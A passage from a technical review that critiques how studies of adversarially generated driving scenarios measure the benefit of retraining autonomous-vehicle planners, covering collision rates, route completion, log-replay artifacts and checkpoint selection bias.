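The lowest of nine readings is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, so the reported rate would be about 23%. With 40 runs per checkpoint, roughly the size of ScenePilot's test for each situation, it would be about 20%. The effect can be large in relative terms at the low rates these papers report. If nine checkpoints each had a true rate of 8%, the lowest reading would average about 4%, close to ChatScene's published 4.3%. Real checkpoints share the same test scenes, so their readings vary together and the bias is probably smaller. The bias can also explain at most a small part of a drop from 55.9%.

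The rule's bias towards timid driving may matter more. If the policy stops more often as training continues, its collision rate falls, so choosing the checkpoint with the fewest collisions favours the most timid one that still passes the completion threshold.

That threshold is very low. Zhang, Xu and Li set it at 0.3 because the attacks typically happen after the first 30% of the route, so a car can pass by driving almost up to the attack and then stopping. If the threshold applies to average completion, a car can also pass by staying still in two thirds of runs and finishing the rest.

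### Lower collision rates, but no figures for route completion

In the second follow-up, *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Guo and colleagues introduce ScenGE, a generator that uses a language model to invent one attacker and then alters the paths of four background vehicles to block the ego vehicle's view and escape routes. Like the other two teams, they fine-tuned a SAC policy for 500 epochs. SafeBench's overall score combines collisions with nine other measures, including route completion, and has a best possible value of 1.

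| Test and training scenes | Collisions before | Collisions after | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene's test: best older generator | 55.9% | 13.5% | 0.864 |
| ChatScene's test: ChatScene | 55.9% | 4.3% | 0.905 |
| ScenePilot's test: ChatScene | 85.4% | 13.4% | 0.869 |
| ScenePilot's test: ScenePilot | 85.4% | 7.2% | 0.898 |
| ScenGE's test: ScenGE | not reported | 3.1% | 0.947 |

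The papers report route completion under attack only for policies that had not been fine-tuned. Averaged over three reinforcement-learning algorithms, it was 54% in ChatScene's scenes, 57% in ScenePilot's and 47% in ScenGE's. A crash cuts a run short, so a policy that crashes less and keeps driving should complete much more of the route than these policies did.

The overall score is a poor substitute for the missing figures because it penalizes stopping only lightly. Weights of about 0.5 for collisions and 0.05 for route completion reproduce the average scores Zhang, Xu and Li published for the different generators. With these weights, a car that stopped 30% of the way along every route would lose about 0.035 for the distance it did not cover and at most 0.05 for the time it took. If it did nothing else wrong, it would score about 0.915, slightly more than the policy fine-tuned on ChatScene.

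There are signs of worse driving in at least one situation. When the ego vehicle had to negotiate a crossing with other traffic, the policy trained on ChatScene never crashed but scored only 0.862, while the policy trained on scenes from an older generator crashed in 9% of runs and scored 0.915. The ChatScene policy must have done considerably worse on the other measures, though the paper doesn't report which ones.

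But the fine-tuned policies can't all have avoided crashes by standing still. In ScenePilot's test, the policy trained on ChatScene still crashed in 55% of lane-changing scenes and 40% of unprotected left turns. A stationary car probably wouldn't crash that often unless others drove into it. ScenGE's score of 0.947 is also too high for a policy that stops 30% of the way along every route and waits there until time runs out. Some of the policies may have learned to avoid the attacks properly, while others mostly learned to stop.

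Even without the stopping problem, it would be hard to tell how much each generator contributed. Training on any of the four older generators' scenes reduced collisions in ChatScene's test to between 13.5% and 21.6%, so most of the drop did not depend on ChatScene. The 9% improvement in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point difference between the best older generator (13.5%) and ChatScene (4.3%). The experiment had no matched control trained on the same routes without attacks. As in KING's frozen test, the researchers also selected many of the test scenes because the original policy crashed in them.

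ScenePilot's advantage over ChatScene depends on the situation. The policy trained on ScenePilot crashed in 12.5% of lane-changing scenes and 7.5% of left turns, far less often than the policy trained on ChatScene. But it crashed more often than the ChatScene policy when there was an obstacle, in 20% of runs compared with 5% on a straight road, and in 17.5% compared with 2.5% at a turn.

The comparison between ScenGE and its rivals is even weaker. All five rival results in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning table match ChatScene's published averages to three decimal places, in both collision rate and overall score. The results were probably copied from the ChatScene paper, in which case the policies did not all face the same test scenes. Liu and colleagues also say that fine-tuning reduced the collision rate by 3.1%, but 3.1% was the collision rate after fine-tuning.

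Apart from ScenGE's comparison with recorded nuScenes driving, none of these papers tests the fine-tuned policies in traffic without generated attacks. This gap is serious when researchers select policies by collision rate. Rempe and colleagues did much the same with STRIVE's rule-based planner, and its regular driving got worse.

The starting policy is also much weaker than the imitation-learned planners in this field. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn attacks against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them on several other systems. The SAC policy crashed in 79% of them, AIM-BEV in 15% and TransFuser in 16%. A large reduction in the SAC policy's crashes is therefore little evidence of how much AIM-BEV could improve. An imitation-learned planner would also be more likely to learn to stop from its labels, such as the always-brake label that Seyam and colleagues tried.

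### Training on attacks that leave a way through

One remedy is to avoid scenarios in which stopping is the best response. Ruan and colleagues partly do this by calculating whether the ego vehicle could still escape by braking or swerving at its physical limits if it reacted instantly. When the margin for escape gets too small, they train the attacker to restore it. But a scenario can pass this check even if the ego vehicle can escape only by stopping and staying stopped.

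In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires their rule-based expert to avoid a collision and complete at least 85% of the route. The expert brakes when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and speeds up if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear.

Mei and colleagues use the expert's results to retrain CAT's trajectory generator. They train it on pairs of attacks on the same scene, one that the expert could solve and one that it could not, to make the solvable attack more likely. If the expert fails against every candidate, they prefer the attack that let it get further. The retrained generator's attacks were still close calls, with an average minimum time to collision of about 0.58 seconds.

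They also change how often each scenario appears in training. A second network predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the current policy will succeed in a scenario. As input, it takes the policy's actions in 149 standard traffic states, along with its actions and estimated returns in states from an earlier run of that scenario. Every 25,000 training steps, the system updates its predictions and gives each scenario the weight

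$$W = 1 - \hat p$$

A scenario that the policy has a 20% chance of solving therefore appears eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. Mei and colleagues call the approach learnability-guided, but the formula measures only difficulty. It gives the most weight to scenarios that the policy is certain to fail, including any that are impossible to solve, so it depends on the generator having already removed most of the impossible ones.

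These tests used 98 recorded Waymo scenes instead of SafeBench. The table compares six ways of training the policy, again by reinforcement learning. Regular driving here means log replay.

| Training scenes and selection | Collisions, regular | Route completion, regular | Collisions, attacked | Route completion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
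| CAT attacks, random | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks, random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks, fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% |
| Solvable attacks, past performance | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% |
| Solvable attacks, predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

The full method reduced regular collisions by 6.9 percentage points and raised route completion by 5.6 points compared with training on recorded traffic alone. Part of the rise in route completion comes from fewer crashes, but a policy that had learned to avoid crashes by stopping would have lost that gain. The full method also needed about 564,000 training steps to get regular collisions below 16%, compared with 950,000 for ordinary CAT training.

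How much each part of the method helped is less clear. Making the attacks solvable lowered regular collisions by 1.2 points, which is within the spread between training runs. Route completion rose by 2.1 points, a slightly clearer improvement. Choosing scenarios by predicted failure lowered collisions by another 3 points, while the spreads for the two versions were 2.6 and 1.8 points.

The results also provide little evidence that unsolvable attacks had made the policy overly cautious. Training on CAT's unfiltered attacks raised route completion in regular driving from 73.7% to 75.7%. The expert had failed against only about 4% of the generator's candidate attacks, perhaps too few to make stopping worthwhile. Unsolvable attacks could do more harm where they are common, but Mei and colleagues did not vary their share.

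Selecting scenarios by a fixed difficulty score made the policy drive less far than selecting them at random. Its collision rate in regular driving was almost the same, at 14.7% against 14.8% with random selection, but its route completion was 3.4 points lower, a difference that collision rates alone would not have shown.

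## Tests on recorded traffic

Recorded traffic contains no adversarially generated behavior, so a retrained planner cannot do well on it by learning the patterns of one scenario generator. Most recordings are easy, so a difference between two planners often depends on a handful of scenes. A bigger problem is that the surrounding cars follow the paths they took around a human driver, even when the planner drives differently.

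### Crashes the human driver never had

Suppose the human drove at 12 m/s with another car 14 m behind at the same speed. The planner detects someone standing at the kerb and slows to 8 m/s. Under log replay, the car behind keeps to its recorded 12 m/s, closes the gap at 4 m/s and hits the ego vehicle after 3.5 seconds. A real driver would have slowed down. In an eight-second test, the same collision happens if the planner averages only 1.75 m/s less than the human did.

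Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures from each of two policies trained at Waymo, one by imitation alone and one by imitation combined with reinforcement learning. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the imitation policy's, a replayed car hit the ego vehicle because the ego vehicle had departed from the recording. If these shares hold across the hardest test scenes, excluding such crashes would raise the combined policy's reduction in failures from 38% to about 55%. Some of the crashes may still be the planner's fault, since a car that slows in the middle of a junction for no reason is dangerous in real traffic too.

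Replay gets worse as the ego vehicle moves further from the human's path. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which Diffusion Planner's trajectory differed clearly from the human's. When the other vehicles kept to their recorded motion, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of the scenes. They chose the scenes for this kind of conflict, so the figure doesn't measure how often replay fails in ordinary tests.

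Replay can also hide a planner's faults. The recorded cars had already made room for the human driver, so a planner that reproduces the human's path will not crash even if it ignores all other traffic. In *REINS* (2026), making recorded highway cars react to the ego vehicle raised collision rates slightly, from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for another. Reactive traffic also makes it harder to compare a planner with the human driver, because the human's replayed path cannot adjust to cars that now move differently. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why its controller did slightly better than the recorded human on following distance.

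If retraining makes a planner more cautious than its control, log replay will probably record some crashes that real drivers would have prevented. A small rise in collisions under log replay is therefore weak evidence that retraining harmed the planner.

### What distance from the human path measures

Open-loop scoring avoids these rear-end crashes because it never executes the plan. Instead, it penalises departures from the human's recorded trajectory, even safe ones. For example, if the human drove past a pedestrian on the kerb at a steady 10 m/s, a planner that slows to 8 m/s is 6 m behind the human after three seconds. Another planner keeps its speed but drifts 1 m sideways into a parked car. The second planner scores much better because it stays closer to the human's recorded position.

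For ScenGE's test on nuScenes, Liu and colleagues picked 140 segments (2,700 images) by hand, each with a latent risk such as a pedestrian standing at the roadside. They ran their reinforcement-learning policy on these segments before and after fine-tuning it on ScenGE's attacks. After fine-tuning, its output was 21.7% closer to the human driver's trajectory.

The paper concludes that the policy makes safer decisions and that its robustness carries over to real-world data. But the tests did not count collisions, and a policy can move closer to the human's path by reacting less to the pedestrian. The comparison also lacks a version fine-tuned for as long without attacks. It is unclear how the policy drove from images, because its only inputs in SafeBench are four numbers.

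### Adv-BMT: a closed-loop test on unmodified recordings

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did count collisions. Its generator first chooses the time, angle and speed at which a new vehicle will hit the ego vehicle. A neural network then predicts the new vehicle's earlier motion, working backwards step by step from the collision. Simple rules reject vehicles that barely move or turn too sharply.

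The team used TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy on 500 recorded Waymo scenes and one generated collision for each. A control policy trained on the recordings alone. They trained each version eight times and tested it on 100 other recordings, first unmodified and then with an Adv-BMT attacker added. "Adapting" in the table means the generator generated new attacks against the current policy during training.

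| Training scenes | Collisions, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Collisions, attacked | Route completion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only (control) | 14% | 72% | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded and CAT, fixed | 14% | 71% | 29% | 62% |
| Recorded and STRIVE, fixed | 13% | 73% | 29% | 63% |
| Recorded and SEAL, fixed | 12% | 71% | 31% | 60% |
| Recorded and Adv-BMT, fixed | 11% | 73% | 25% | 63% |
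| CAT, adapting | 10% | 74% | 22% | 63% |
| Adv-BMT, adapting | 9% | 74% | 22% | 63% |

With fixed attacks, training with Adv-BMT prevented about three crashes in 100 recordings. Luck in training probably doesn't explain this, since the collision rate varied by only about 2 points between runs. The number of extra scenes doesn't explain it either, because the other generators supplied just as many and did less well. But all the runs used the same 100 test recordings, and a difference of three crashes could easily disappear on another 100.

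Renewing the attacks seems to have mattered more than the choice of generator. Fine-tuning on CAT's fixed attacks gave no improvement on recorded traffic, while fine-tuning on its adapting attacks cut collisions by 4 points. This is in line with the 6.5-point drop in CAT's original log-replay test.

Fewer collisions may not mean fewer failures overall. A separate cost measure hardly changed on the recordings: it was 0.39 for the control, 0.38 with Adv-BMT's fixed attacks and 0.39 with its adapting ones. This cost is far higher than the collision rate, so it must include other failures. The simulator also penalises leaving the road, and some runs that no longer ended in a crash may have ended off the road instead, as happened in *SEAL*'s tests of CAT.

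### OnCue: how much of the gain comes from driving slowly

In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled test on LatentDriver, a learned planner that copied expert labels. They inserted a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into Waymo recordings so that it emerged from behind other traffic at a chosen moment. They then searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe response and used it as the label. They fine-tuned the planner on equal parts of these demonstrations and ordinary recordings. The control trained for the same number of steps on ordinary recordings alone.

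The main test used 484 new scenes in which the ego vehicle could still avoid the hazard after it came into view. The last two columns cover a larger set of 644 scenes. Distance is how far the planner drove in eight seconds with the hazard removed.

| Version | Collisions with the hazard | Contact with other road users | Distance without the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.3% | 17.5% | 103.1 m |
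| Recordings only (matched control) | 78.4% | 0.4% | 71.1 m |
| Recordings and demonstrations | 23.7% | 4.6% | 58.4 m |

A drop of 55 points is very large, but the retrained planner also covered 18% less distance than the control when there was nothing to avoid, possibly in part because the demonstrations never speed up. To measure the effect of the lower speed, Ma and colleagues slowed the control until it covered the same distance. The slowed control achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions without learning anything about hidden hazards.

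The rest looks more like a real response to the hazard. In about 115 scenes, the retrained planner drove at least as far as the control when the hazard was removed. In those scenes, it still cut collisions from 77% to 42%.

Contact with other road users rose from 0.4% to 4.6%. The background traffic was replayed from logs, so some of these contacts may be with cars that could not slow down for a slower ego vehicle. It is hard to tell these contacts from the planner's mistakes.

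### Training on the hardest recorded scenes

Developers with large fleets can also find difficult scenes in their own recordings. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) did this at Waymo in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They used simulations in which planners under development had crashed or nearly crashed to train a network to predict such outcomes from the recording alone. The network then scored more than five million ten-second segments from 14,000 hours of driving.

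The planner trained on the selected segments learned by imitation, through a combination of behaviour cloning and MGAIL. In MGAIL, a second network is trained to distinguish the planner's driving from a human's, and the planner is adjusted to make the two harder to tell apart. The planner drives in simulation during this training, so it also practises in states it reached itself. The table gives results on 20,000 unselected segments, averaged over ten training runs. Failures include collisions, leaving the road and leaving the route, and progress is measured relative to the human driver.

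| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth, weighted gradually towards hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on ten times as much ordinary driving made no difference, but choosing better segments cut collisions by about 15%, a little over two standard errors. Training only on the hardest tenth made the planner follow its route less reliably and leave the road more often in easy scenes. The gradual schedule kept most of the safety gain and avoided much of this damage. Anyone who fine-tunes on adversarially generated scenarios faces the same trade-off when choosing how much ordinary driving to mix in.

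Lu and colleagues later selected scenes in a similar way for a policy that combined imitation and reinforcement learning. The combined policy did better than imitation alone on the hardest scenes but not on unselected ones, where it failed in 2.8% of runs and the best imitation policy failed in 2.5%, a difference within the spread between training runs. When both trained on the hardest tenth of scenes, the combined policy covered 88% of the human's distance and the imitation policy covered 97%. The combined policy earned no reward for progress. In a follow-up test, adding a small progress reward recovered much of the lost distance without a large loss of safety.

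### SimScale: hundreds of thousands of simulated recoveries

Tian and colleagues enlarged their training set of about 100,000 real scenes by moving the ego vehicle up to 20 m along the road and 2 m sideways from its recorded position, letting the surrounding cars react, and rendering new camera images. They tried two experts to drive on from the new position. One steered back towards the human's recorded position and produced 147,000 usable scenes. The other followed PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and produced 237,000.

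The tests cover three kinds of planner, each trained from scratch on the combined data. LTF predicts a single trajectory, DiffusionDrive generates several, and GTRS-Dense scores a fixed set of candidates. LTF and DiffusionDrive learned to imitate the PDM-Closed expert in the simulated scenes, while GTRS-Dense learned from scores alone. Of the two tests, *navtest* contains 12,146 recorded scenes, and *navhard* combines 244 difficult recorded scenes with 4,164 synthetic ones. Both produce an overall score out of 100. The last column gives the score for at-fault collisions alone, where 100 means none.

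| Planner | Overall, *navhard* | Overall, *navtest* | Collision score, *navtest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 → 30.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 97.7 → 98.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 98.4 → 98.5 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 → 46.9 | 82.3 → 84.6 | 97.6 → 98.4 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 → 48.0 | 84.0 → 84.6 | 97.6 → 97.6 |

Every planner's overall score improved, but collisions in recorded traffic changed much less. For LTF and DiffusionDrive, more of the gain on *navtest* came from staying within the drivable area. The improvement on *navhard* may also be partly due to similarity between the training and test data, since the same rendering technique produced the synthetic scenes in both.

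The smaller GTRS-Dense network's score is 46.9 here but 45.9 in the ablation on expert labels discussed earlier. Three of the paper's tables give 46.9, so the smaller network probably did slightly better without labels too.

Two of the findings are also relevant to adversarial retraining. The rule-based expert's labels worked better than labels that led back to the human's path, by 0.4 to 3.1 points on *navhard*. LTF stopped improving once it had as many simulated scenes as real ones, whereas DiffusionDrive kept improving. Tian and colleagues explain that similar situations may have several correct escapes, which are hard to learn for a planner that can output only one. AIM-BEV also outputs only one, so a much larger set of KING scenarios might not have helped it much.

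Letting traffic react during data generation helped a little. The two GTRS-Dense networks scored 0.7 and 1.1 points higher with 120,000 reactive scenes than with 141,000 non-reactive ones. This advantage may not hold everywhere, because in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a model trained among reactive cars collided less in the first second of a run, but one trained on log replay did better between four and six seconds.

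### Comparisons at equal budget

Neither the Waymo experiments nor SimScale included adversarial scenes, so they cannot show whether such scenes are more useful than other training data. The direct comparisons are small. Seyam and colleagues found that training on 50 attacks reduced crashes far more than training on 50 recovery scenes, but they measured this in a simulated crash test. In AdvSim's matched comparison, P3 was trained on either attacks or difficult real scenes, and the results on the original recordings differed by only about one collision in 409 scenes.

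There is no good evidence that fine-tuning on generated attacks improves a planner's results on recorded traffic more than fine-tuning on an equal amount of difficult real driving. None of these studies compared the two at a scale close to SimScale's. Generated attacks could still be useful to a developer whose fleet is too small to record many difficult scenes.

### No crash rates from real roads

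None of the retraining papers, from KING to OnCue, reports real-world crash rates before and after retraining. Both Waymo papers used real recordings, but their results come from simulation.

Liu and colleagues staged two ScenGE scenarios with a vehicle on a closed road, running each 15 times at reduced speed. In 11 of 15 runs, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. In 9 of 15, it failed to change course for an accelerating scooter during a left turn. This is evidence that the scenarios can cause trouble outside a simulator. The team did not retrain the vehicle and repeat the trial, so the results don't show whether retraining helps.

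Collecting evidence on the road would take a lot of driving. If retraining prevented one crash in five, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 180 crashes with the old planner and 144 with the new one over the same distance. Developers also change maps, sensors and other software between releases, so to attribute a drop in crashes to retraining, they would have to run both planners on similar routes during the same period.
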